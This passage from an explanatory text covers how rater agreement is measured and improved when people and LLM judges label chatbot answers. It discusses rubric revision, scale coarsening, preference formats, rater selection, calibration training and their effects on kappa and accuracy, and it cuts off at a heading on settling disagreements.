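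A second judge can expose this kind of error. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small open models label chatbot answers to simulated patients' questions about mental health. The average kappa between judges was only 0.118. Two judges agreed 79 per cent of the time on whether an answer advised managing symptoms at home. The third labelled nearly every answer "yes", so it agreed with the other two only 31 and 25 per cent of the time.

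The choice of judge could reverse a conclusion. One judge's labels showed that patients who wrote with little detail were more likely to be advised to see a doctor than those who wrote in detail. Another judge's labels for the same answers showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues had no human labels to show which was right, and they recommend using several judges and reporting how well the judges agree. Larger models may agree more often.

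Several judges may still make the same error, and people may make it too. If raters and judges all favour longer answers, the judges will agree with each other and with the raters, and could pass both replacement tests. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a judge shares with the raters. Detecting them takes a separate experiment, such as the one in which Yang and colleagues made the weaker legal document the longer one.

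## What changing the rubric does to agreement

Raters often agree more after someone rewrites their instructions. The best evidence is a hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, who randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20. The groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
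|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help. Raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave a personal view, which suggests they fell back on their own opinions. Detailed guidelines reduced disagreement from more than a quarter of comparisons between raters to about 6 per cent. The prevalence effect can't explain the jump in kappa, because the figures imply that chance agreement was between 67 and 71 per cent in all three groups.

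The experiment has two limits for someone revising a rubric for chatbot answers. It used social media posts rather than model outputs, and it doesn't show which part of the guidelines made the difference.

### Revising a vague criterion

The main changes to a rubric address different causes of disagreement. Defining a term stops raters from giving it different meanings. Examples do this too, and they show raters where the boundary between ratings falls. Splitting a broad quality into yes-or-no criteria means raters don't have to weigh one aspect against another. A coarser scale has fewer boundaries for an answer to fall near. Asking raters which answer they prefer removes differences in strictness. A rule for edge cases settles recurring disputes in advance.

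Suppose Ana and Ben are labelling the two headache answers for helpfulness, and a designer revises the criterion each time they disagree.

| Change | Instruction to raters | What Ana and Ben still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Rate how helpful the answer is, from 1 to 5." | Ana wants clear instructions, while Ben wants reassurance and a full account |
| Define the term | "Helpful means that the reader would know what to do next." | How much guidance earns a 4 and how much a 5 |
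| Coarsen the scale | "Would the reader know what to do next, yes or no?" | Whether advice for tonight is enough without advice for an emergency |
| Split the criterion | "(a) Does the answer give the reader something to do tonight? (b) Does it name a symptom that calls for urgent care?" | Whether "see a doctor if the pain lasts the week" satisfies (b) |
| Add a rule | "For (b), a time limit alone does not count." | Whether "if it gets really bad" satisfies (b) |
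| Add examples | "Count 'a stiff neck'. Do not count 'if it gets worse'." | Nothing, for these two answers |

Ana and Ben now agree that the short answer meets only (a) and the long one only (b). Ben still likes the sympathy in the long answer and Ana still finds it tiresome, but the revisions removed that difference of taste from the labels.

### Clearer instructions and examples

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, revised their instructions in a similar way. They hired experts to judge answers from models that handle images as well as text. Three experts judged whether each answer was correct and which of two was better. In pilot rounds, some of them flagged debatable points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the photo was unclear. The revised instructions told the experts to look for major errors and major omissions.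 A caption that said only "this is a photo of a person" now counted as inadequate, even if it was true.

The share of answers on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 61 to 75 per cent. With three raters and two labels, that is a rise in raw pairwise agreement from 74 to about 83 per cent. Agreement on which answer was better rose from 63 to 75 per cent. Yasunaga and colleagues had no control group, so practice or easier items may have contributed. The revision also changed the meaning of "correct". An answer that confidently says the liquid is oil might now count as correct, although some users would object to the unsupported claim.

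*ResearchRubrics* measured the effect of examples separately, by adding a few short ones in brackets to each criterion and checking how well an automated judge then matched human experts. The examples raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, by 1.2 to 2.8 points when the labels were "met" and "not met", and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when "partly met" was also an option. (The paper's text gives 3 to 4 per cent for two labels, which is higher than its table shows.) These gains are small, and they apply to agreement between the judge and people, not agreement among people.

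Adding examples to a rubric can also lower agreement. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave edited rubrics to two automated judges and compared their scores with existing human scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on whether two sets of scores put each pair of items in the same order. For word choice in one set of student essays, adding context and three scored examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.55 to 0.51.

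The same kind of edit made little difference when the judges assessed whether models had followed instructions. The example essays answered the same question as the essays being assessed, but the instruction-following examples used different criteria from those the judges were applying. This suggests that an example needs to illustrate the exact criterion in use, which takes a lot of work when every prompt has its own rubric.

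### Splitting a quality into yes-or-no criteria

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that Mallinar and colleagues significantly improved agreement between raters by replacing rating scales with detailed yes-or-no criteria. HealthBench's criteria are also all yes-or-no, but physicians still disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases, so the survey's claim that such criteria eliminate ambiguity at its root is too strong.

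Agreement on separate criteria is also easy to misread. Suppose Ana and Ben agree 70 per cent of the time on whether an answer is helpful. When three criteria replace that question, they agree on each one 90 per cent of the time. If their disagreements on the three are unrelated, they will fill in the whole checklist identically only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The original 70 per cent should be compared with their agreement on the final score or verdict the checklist produces.

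Splitting a criterion makes most sense when it contains two questions. van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, revised a 21-item checklist for judging how well research articles report their methods. For one item, judges had to decide whether an article gave the size of each group for all the statistical models tested. Automated judges often answered yes when they found the sizes for one model, while the human expert answered no unless the article gave them for all. The revised checklist has one item for the final model and another for all the models.

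After van der Kuil and colleagues reworded their rubric, Fleiss's kappa for five automated judges and the expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 across 38 articles. But they also added examples and deleted four troublesome items, including one on which the judges had matched the expert only about 10 per cent of the time. Deleting items like that raises average agreement even if raters score the remaining items no more consistently, so the effect of the new wording is uncertain.

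Huynh and colleagues found no general advantage in splitting. The table shows tau between judges and people for how well models had followed instructions.

| Judge | One overall score | Criteria judged separately | Criteria judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The overall scores ran from 1 to 5 and the criteria were yes-or-no, so the comparison is rough. The difference between the last two columns is more informative because only the presentation changed. When a judge received all the criteria at once, it strongly favoured "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences later verdicts. People filling in a long checklist might do the same, but this experiment tested only automated judges.

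### Coarser scales

Merging levels of a scale can't reduce raw agreement, because two raters who gave the same score will still match. But kappa can rise or fall, depending on which levels the designer merges.

Suppose Ana and Ben rate 100 answers from 1 to 4, and each of them uses every score 25 times. They agree on all the 1s and all the 4s. They also agree on 20 of the 50 answers in the middle, and on the remaining 30 one gives a 2 and the other a 3.

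| Scale | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All four levels | 70% | 0.60 |
| 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 1 against 2, 3 and 4 | 100% | 1.00 |

A designer who wanted the highest kappa would choose the scale in the last row, which only identifies the worst answers. If a company needed to know which answers were good enough to publish, the scale in the middle row might be more useful, even though it has the lowest kappa.

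Raters usually agree more on coarser scales. Agreement rose, for example, when Ganguli and colleagues reduced their red-team ratings to two categories. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review, also reports that finer labels lower agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged corrections made by the language model Minerva-7B. Their kappa was 0.68 with two levels but lower with five, for which the paper gives both 0.45 and 0.54.

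An earlier round of the same study compared one person's ratings with those of an automated judge. Kappa was 0.76 with two levels and 0.42 with five. On the two-level scale, the judge seemed to agree with the person more than a second person did, but the five-level scale showed that it was missing distinctions that people made.

*ResearchRubrics* merged "partly met" with "not met", which raised macro F1 between judges and experts from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. Some of that rise is due to chance agreement, which is higher with fewer labels. A judge that guessed at random, using each label as often as the experts did, would score about 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two. But if we rescale the best results so that guessing scores zero, they still rise from 0.35 to 0.52. The merger didn't change the ranking of the three research agents, though a developer trying to improve one agent might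 still want to know which criteria it had partly met.

Using fewer levels does not always improve agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and automated judges agreed with each other most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. Reliability within each group was nearly perfect, so people and judges must have been using the scales differently. Measuring only agreement among people would have missed this difference.

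### Preferences instead of scores

Many researchers collect preferences because they expect them to be more reliable than scores. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Thirty-three graduate students scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same answers in pairs. Two students labelled each item. Dsouza and Kovatchev also converted the scores into preferences by treating the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one.

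| Measure | Scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the score or the strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Raw agreement on the better answer, or on neither | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for the better answer | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format was clearly more reliable. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so students could interpret it differently in either format. Asking for a preference removes differences in strictness, but raters can still value different things.

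The same students also gave different labels in the two formats. A student's direct preference matched the one implied by their scores only 60 per cent of the time, although most of the mismatches involved a tie and only 12 per cent were reversals. Most items that caused serious disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. However, the students didn't repeat either format, so their labels, and therefore the items in dispute, might have changed even if the format had stayed the same.

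In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both scored and compared the same paintings, and they agreed more when comparing. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for rankings based on preferences and 0.697 for those based on scores. The advantage of preferences tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. One possible reason for the advantage is that scores from 1 to 5 leave many of the 50 paintings in each group tied. Comparing also removes differences in strictness, but that can't explain the advantage, because a strict expert and a lenient one can rank paintings identically.

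The largest difference appears in the legal documents from Yang and colleagues. Lawyers' preferences put the three intended levels of quality in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with only 0.150 for their rubric scores. But the better documents were also longer, so the 0.908 partly reflects the lawyers' preference for longer documents.

A preference also carries less information than a rubric. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* notes that a preference gives no reasons and no grade that still holds when the set of answers changes. The two formats can be combined, though. The review cites a study of US law exams in which an automated judge that used a rubric to compare answers with each other did as well as one that used the rubric to score each answer.

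### More consensus without better labels

Most of these studies treat higher agreement as an improvement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested that assumption with automated judges. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A language model split each rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five judges applied every clause to a sample of items, and the researchers identified the clauses that caused most disagreement.
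3. The language model rewrote those clauses after reading the disputed items and the judges' reasons, and added examples to some of them.
4. The judges scored a new set of items with the original rubric, with the revised one, and with a control version in which the model had rewritten the same number of other clauses.

Han and Kim used human labels only to evaluate the results.

| Items | Change in alpha between judges | Change in agreement with people |
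|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench responses | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chat replies | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Alpha for summaries rose from 0.577 to 0.646, the only change that met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. The control edits left alpha at about 0.57, so the rise depended on which clauses the model rewrote. But the judges' scores came no closer to the experts' ratings of the summaries. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in tau between judges and experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, which is consistent with a small improvement but not a large one.

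The HealthBench result is weaker evidence because the edits affected only 15 per cent of the items, and differences between criteria account for only about 16 per cent of the variation in physicians' labels.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the language model could detect that a clause had two readings but could not tell which one people had used. Suppose two judges think "see a doctor if the pain lasts the week" names an urgent symptom and three think it doesn't. A rewritten clause could bring all five into agreement on either reading, and only the human labels would show which reading was right. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing the control clauses, though chance could explain the differences.

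The study shows that judges can reach a consensus without moving towards human opinion. It doesn't show whether clearer clauses would have helped people agree with each other, because they had labelled the items under the original guidelines. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. They also cite CalibratedRubric, a method that discards criteria on which judges disagree. It improved agreement with people on Yang and colleagues' legal tasks. Consensus can therefore be a useful guide, but researchers need human labels to find out when to rely on it.

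Preliminary checks for the study also exposed a simpler fault in the wording of one HealthBench criterion. A response meets the criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information, but two judges marked it as met by a response that consisted entirely of questions. One of them correctly explained that the response should fail, but then recorded "true". Rewording the criterion as "asks the user for more information", and deducting points when it is met, might avoid the confusion.

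### Rubrics written by a model

A rubric can be clear and still mislead the people who use it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. For each prompt, experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. Two experienced raters then judged 100 of the pairs, once with the experts' criteria and once with criteria written by Google's Gemini. They picked the preferred answer 92 per cent of the time with the experts' criteria but only 61 per cent with Gemini's (guessing would give 50). Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83 per cent with the experts' criteria to 54 per cent with the criteria it had written.

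In one prompt, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so they rewarded an answer that assumed 3 per cent and penalised one that asked for the rate. Two raters using the model-written criteria could easily agree on whether the arithmetic was right, and both would choose the worse answer.

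TICK is a method in which a language model writes a yes-or-no checklist for each prompt. Its checklists contained only 26 per cent of the experts' criteria, and 74 per cent of their items matched nothing the experts had written. Some of the unmatched items may have been reasonable, since the experts kept their lists short. The drop in accuracy is probably larger than it would be on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

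*ResearchRubrics* found a similar problem when a language model expanded expert-written criteria. Macro F1 between a judge and the experts fell by 15 to 22 points. With two labels, it fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than random guessing. The paper suggests that the expansion changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

Han and Kim also had a model rewrite whole rubrics, but told it not to add anything new. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. The harm therefore seems to come from what a model adds or leaves out, not from its wording.

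### When a criterion becomes too narrow

People can cause the same problem by dropping whatever raters find hard to judge. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed much more on whether a reply gave practical advice than on whether it validated the person's emotions. A designer could raise average agreement by deleting the question about validation, but then a reply that gave sound advice coldly or dismissively would get full marks.

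A narrower question can be more reliable and still measure the quality we care about less well. By the earlier formula, the correlation between one rater's labels and that quality is the correlation for the raters' shared view multiplied by √reliability. Suppose that for "is this reply supportive?", the shared view has a correlation of 0.90 with actual supportiveness, but one rater's reliability is only 0.40. That rater's labels then have a correlation of 0.57 with supportiveness. If the narrower "does it give practical advice?" has a reliability of 0.90 but a shared view that correlates only 0.50 with supportiveness, the result is 0.47.

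| Criterion | Reliability of one rater | Correlation with supportiveness, one rater | Correlation with supportiveness, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply supportive? | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The broad criterion is the better measure of supportiveness even with one rater. Extra raters improve it a great deal but hardly help the narrow one. Noise in a broad criterion can be easier to fix than a gap in what a narrow one covers. The narrow criterion would be the better measure if its correlation with supportiveness were 0.70, at least with a single rater.

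Nobody can directly observe how supportive a reply is, so rubric designers need indirect checks. They can ask separate raters for an overall judgement of some of the items and compare it with the rubric's scores. In the instruction-following data that Huynh and colleagues used, the same three experts gave overall scores and checked individual criteria. Tau between the overall scores and the share of criteria met was only about 0.53 to 0.55. Some of that disagreement is noise, but some may come from qualities the criteria omit or from giving every criterion equal weight.

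The most useful items to read are those where rubric scores and overall judgements disagree strongly. If people keep rejecting answers that meet every criterion, their reasons may reveal a missing criterion. But if their overall judgements keep favouring longer answers that contain nothing extra, the rubric may be the better measure.

Designers can also write a bad answer that meets the criteria. "Take a painkiller. A stiff neck is an emergency." satisfies both final headache criteria, but it omits what to do about a stiff neck and when to see a doctor if the headache persists. If that answer gets full marks, the rubric needs another criterion.

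RubricBench suggests that missing criteria can make judgements less accurate. Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer 75.4 per cent of the time when given two of the experts' criteria, chosen at random for each prompt, and 85.3 per cent of the time when given eight. A designer who deletes a criterion because raters disagree about it should therefore test accuracy with and without it, and restore it if accuracy falls.

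## What selecting and training raters does to agreement

Researchers can also raise agreement without changing the rubric, by choosing raters with a test, teaching them the rubric, or correcting them while they work. Training changes how a person labels, whereas selection only changes who does the labelling. Correction can stop raters drifting away from the rubric, but it may also teach them to guess what the person checking their work would say.

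Many projects both select and train raters, then report a single agreement figure. In *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, every rater completed a calibration phase before labelling model answers, and only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels could continue. If the remaining raters agree well, they may have learned the standard during calibration, or the threshold may have removed those who didn't.

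Suppose half the candidates for a labelling job choose correctly between two equally common labels 90 per cent of the time, and the other half only 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, two candidates picked at random will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A perfect test would admit only the better half, who agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Training that raised the weaker half to 90 per cent accuracy would also bring agreement to 82 per cent.

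Real tests are less exact. With 20 items and a pass mark of 75 per cent, nearly all the better candidates would pass, but so would 42 per cent of the weaker ones. With 100 items, only about 16 per cent of the weaker ones would pass.

### A calibration round

A calibration round teaches raters the rubric and then checks whether they have learned it. A careful one might go like this:

1. People who know the rubric well label some items independently, settle their differences, and write a reason for each final label. These become the reference labels.
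2. The trainer divides the items into a practice set and a retest set, each with clear and borderline cases.
3. Raters label the practice items alone.
4. The trainer shows them the reference labels and reasons, and they discuss the items they got wrong.
5. The trainer adds any new ruling to the rubric.
6. Raters label the retest items alone, and the trainer compares their labels with the reference labels and with each other.

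Suppose Ana decides that "see a doctor if the pain lasts the week" names a symptom that calls for urgent care. She then learns that the reference label is "no", because a time limit isn't a symptom. The retest should use a different sentence, such as "get help if you're not better by Friday", which Ana will mark correctly only if she has understood the reason.

Raters can get feedback after each practice item or at the end of practice. In a study of people scoring spoken test answers, Davis (2014) showed raters the reference score after each item. With either timing, raters should commit to a label before they see the reference label. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of examiners who score medical students. One of these found that examiners engaged less with a practice video if they already knew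 the panel's score. Some also dismissed the panel's score when its justification didn't convince them. Such objections can be useful, since the reference label might be wrong.

The agreement figure from the last practice round is usually too high to report as the reliability of the finished labels. In *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of medical students' reflective writing, five raters scored essays, discussed them and amended their notes until reliability reached 0.80. Stopping at a target inflates the final figure because raters can reach the target by luck. If the true correlation between two raters' scores is 0.70 and they check it on ten new answers each round, they will reach 0.80 in about a quarter of rounds. Even if they learn nothing, they have roughly a 60 per cent chance of reaching it within three rounds. Measuring agreement again on items from the main job avoids this problem.

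### Short training for raters of generated text

The largest comparison involving generated text found that training helped little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Each person judged five texts. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,170 new people, who each received one of three short trainings. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Another practised on three texts, with the answer and an explanation after each. The third practised on three pairs, each with one human text and one from GPT-3.

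| Training | Correct answers | Krippendorff's alpha, by type of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Instructions | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Practice on single texts | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Practice on pairs | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only practice on single texts improved accuracy significantly overall, and the improvement wasn't significant for any one type of text. People who judged stories after reading the instructions had the highest alpha, 0.11, but were right only 50 per cent of the time. They must have shared some idea of what machine writing looks like, but that idea didn't help them recognise it.

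Practice did change what people paid attention to. The share of comments about a text's content rose from 25 to 50 per cent, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47 to 33 per cent. Clark and colleagues recommend training with examples partly for this reason.

The untrained group came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to training. Spotting a machine's writing is also a different task from judging whether an answer is helpful, and it may have been nearly impossible with these texts. The study shows that a few minutes of training can fail, but it doesn't show that longer training in a workable rubric would fail. The crowdworkers who labelled empathy after an hour of training were no closer to the experts either.

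### Frame-of-reference training

Workplace psychologists have much more evidence on training, mostly from people rating employees. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, divide it into four types. Rater error training warns raters about common biases. Performance dimension training explains the qualities they will rate, and behavioural observation training teaches them to notice and remember what an employee did. Frame-of-reference training, which is much the same as a calibration round, gives raters a shared standard. They learn what good and bad performance looks like on each quality, rate practice examples, and compare their ratings with experts' ratings.

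*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports the average effect of frame-of-reference training on accuracy from two meta-analyses. Woehr and Huffcutt found an effect of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and found an effect of 0.50. If accuracy is normally distributed, an effect of 0.83 puts the average trained rater ahead of about 80 per cent of untrained raters, and an effect of 0.50 puts them ahead of about 69 per cent. The later estimate rests on more evidence, though the two reviews also measured accuracy differently. Roch and colleagues found that training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others.

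"Accuracy" in these studies usually means how close a rater's scores are to experts' scores. For a quality such as warmth, accuracy shows whether raters have learned the experts' standard, which may differ from the users' standard.

Warning raters about biases has worked less well. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced the halo effect, in which a general impression affects every rating, but didn't improve accuracy. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) had also found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy. One explanation is that raters learned to make their scores look more varied. If a chatbot's answer is clear, correct and kind, a rater who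 lowers one of those scores to avoid a halo makes the labels less accurate.

Training can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) compared the parts of frame-of-reference training with a control group. The teaching content raised agreement among raters but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. So a lecture on the rubric may give raters a shared interpretation that isn't the intended one.

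### How far the benefit extends

In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch either an 11-minute video about a nine-point scale for grant proposals or no video. Those who watched it chose the correct score 74 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 0.89, compared with 35 per cent and 0.61 for the others. Professors who had served on many review panels benefited as much as beginners. These large gains could be misleading because the test was narrow.

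But the professors only matched four short descriptions, copied from the scale's official definitions, to the scores the video had just explained. They didn't read any proposals. Knowing that a 5 means "strong with at least one moderate weakness" doesn't help two people agree on whether a weakness is moderate. Sattler and colleagues call their result a probable best case, and note that earlier studies of full proposals found reliabilities of only about 0.2 to 0.4. With four items, the reliability estimates are also imprecise, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

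Training has had mixed results in medical examinations, where examiners watch real or acted performances. The largest trial that Thampy and colleagues describe, from 2026, involved 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. One group spent 35 minutes on two benchmark videos, one excellent and one borderline, with explanations and discussion. Both groups then scored two new performances. Training had no effect on overall accuracy, but it improved scoring of the borderline performance and brought outlying examiners closer to the rest. These findings need repeating because they were secondary results and involved only one borderline performance. They do make sense, though, since training can't do much for items that everyone already labels correctly.

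In a 2014 study of 21 physicians, those who attended a 90-minute workshop gave lower scores than the others, but their scores were no closer to the expert panel's. If every rater lowers every score by a point, their agreement stays the same, but a company that counts answers below a pass mark will report many more failures.

Longer training hasn't reliably worked better. In a 1980 study, examiners gained no measurable benefit from two more hours of training, although they were retested after two months and may have forgotten some of it. *Rater Training in Medical Education* reports a trial in which 44 surgeons took either a short or an immersive course. Those on the short course matched the expert score 80 per cent of the time and those on the immersive course 88 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly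 assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none and found no significant effect.

There is even less evidence on correcting raters while they work. Thampy and colleagues describe one programme in which trainers observed examiners at a live examination and gave them feedback, but the only outcome measured was how much the examiners felt they had learned.

### Before-and-after figures

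OpenAI's early projects on human feedback used selection, training and correction together. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave contractors detailed instructions for comparing summaries, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and gave them regular feedback. They also monitored how often the contractors agreed with the researchers, which was 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

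That 77 per cent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54, compared with 0.28 for the hired raters who judged summaries in OpenAI's 2019 project. Closer contact with raters may well have helped, but OpenAI had also changed the models and asked raters to choose between two summaries instead of four. Nobody labelled the 2020 summaries without the extra training, so the figures can't show how much it contributed.

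*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) had seven psychology graduate students label chatbot answers to people seeking mental health support, using 20 attributes such as empathy and directiveness. The students then attended a workshop to resolve disagreements and labelled again. Six of them moved closer to the experts' labels, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh moved further away, and the researchers excluded that person.

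The paper concludes that calibration was effective, because all six retained raters improved, but the seventh rater, who got worse, had been excluded. If each rater had been equally likely to improve or decline, at least six of the seven would have improved about 6 per cent of the time. The result is some evidence of real improvement, but the improvement could have come from practice, or from remembering the discussion if the same answers appeared in both rounds. All seven attended the workshop, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

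Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested 85 students before training, just after it and a month later. The students got better at recalling events from a film each time, but the improvement didn't depend on the type of training they had received. A project without a control group could easily have credited its own training for the improvement.

Very large improvements are harder to explain by practice alone. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, a study of how well trainee doctors teach, reliability between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. Training probably helped, but the two figures are comparable only if the teaching sessions rated before and after it were equally varied.

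### Selecting people who share the researchers' views

Before hiring InstructGPT's contractors, OpenAI tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Candidates usually needed about 75 per cent agreement on each to pass. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts and asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise.

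Critics can object that a test like this selects for opinion as well as skill. Suppose all candidates are equally careful and give the answer they intend 90 per cent of the time. On half of the test pairs, everyone has the same preference. On the other half, the choice depends on length, and 60 per cent of candidates prefer short answers, as the researchers do, while 40 per cent prefer long ones. Candidates who prefer short answers will match the researchers about 90 per cent of the time and mostly pass, while those who prefer long answers will match them about 50 per cent of the time and mostly fail.

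| Candidates | Agreement before selection | Agreement after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Half are right 90% of the time and half 70% | 68% | 82% |
| All are careful, but 40% prefer longer answers | 67% | 82% |

Agreement improves by almost the same amount for both teams, but selection removed errors from the first team's labels and a large minority's preferences from the second's. A reward model trained on the second team's labels would learn to predict that people nearly always prefer short answers.

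Screening raters is usually defended on the grounds that applying a standard requires people who will apply it. If a company's policy says health answers must name urgent symptoms, a rater who ignores such warnings because they seem alarmist isn't contributing a valuable minority view. This defence works for prescriptive labelling, provided the test's reference labels follow from the written standard. It doesn't justify testing candidates on which answer they like better and then presenting the selected raters' choices as what people prefer. OpenAI's test of overall answer quality is open to that criticism, while its test of sensitive content is easier to defend as training for a policy.

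*PLLuM* shows a similar tension. Prompts on controversial or toxic topics went only to raters affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. That may be a sensible way to apply a safety policy, but these are the topics the wider public is most likely to disagree about.

For descriptive labelling, researchers can test whether candidates are paying attention without testing their opinions. They might include a pair in which one answer addresses a different question, or repeat a few clear-cut pairs later. Researchers who exclude people for disagreeing can at least report how this affected the results. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reported the effect of excluding one rater, a decision made by a separate quality-control team. Restoring that rater's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4 to 72.3 per cent. One person could hardly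 have changed it much when there were 933 other reviews, but a project that rejects a third of its candidates might find a much larger effect.

### Did raters learn the rubric or a habit?

Raters can pass a retest without having learned the rubric. Suppose the rubric passes answers that name an urgent symptom, such as a stiff neck, and in the practice set those answers are all long and the rest are short. A rater could learn to pass long answers and fail short ones, and still do well on a retest with the same pattern. The retest therefore needs some short answers that name an urgent symptom and some long ones that don't.

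In a 2023 study included in Thampy and colleagues' review, 36 physiotherapists scored videos of an examination, and half of them then took two 90-minute training sessions. The trained group scored new videos more accurately than the control group straight after training and also a month later, which is a stricter test. Raters who were already accurate before training didn't benefit.

Testing raters on new items shows whether they can apply what they learned, but they may have learned rulings that the trainer never wrote into the rubric. Researchers can check for this by giving the rubric to outside raters who did not receive the training. The percentages in this invented example measure agreement with the reference labels.

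| Trained raters, practice items | Trained raters, new items | Outside raters, new items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 91% | The written rubric is enough |
| 95% | 93% | 74% | Training taught rulings that the rubric leaves out |
| 95% | 75% | 74% | Trained raters memorised the practice items |

The outside raters should first label the same number of practice items without feedback, since practice alone can improve accuracy. If they still do much worse, the trainer can write down the missing rulings and repeat the test with new raters. This test matters most when other teams or an automated judge will use the rubric, because they won't have had the training.

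Outside raters can also reveal what selection has left out, if researchers ask them which answers they prefer rather than to apply the rubric. Contractors OpenAI hired without screening preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened contractors did. This is reassuring about the general direction of training, but the two models differed so much in how well they followed instructions that the comparison could easily have missed a narrower taste shared by the screened contractors, such as a preference for longer answers.

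## Adjudication, extra raters and the removal of disputed labels

Even well-trained raters will give some answers conflicting labels. Most reward models and benchmarks need a single label for each answer, so researchers either turn the conflicting labels into one (adjudication) or delete the answer. Both can make the final labels more accurate. But if researchers calculate agreement only afterwards, it may be a very poor measure of how reliable the original labels were.

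### Ways to settle a disagreement

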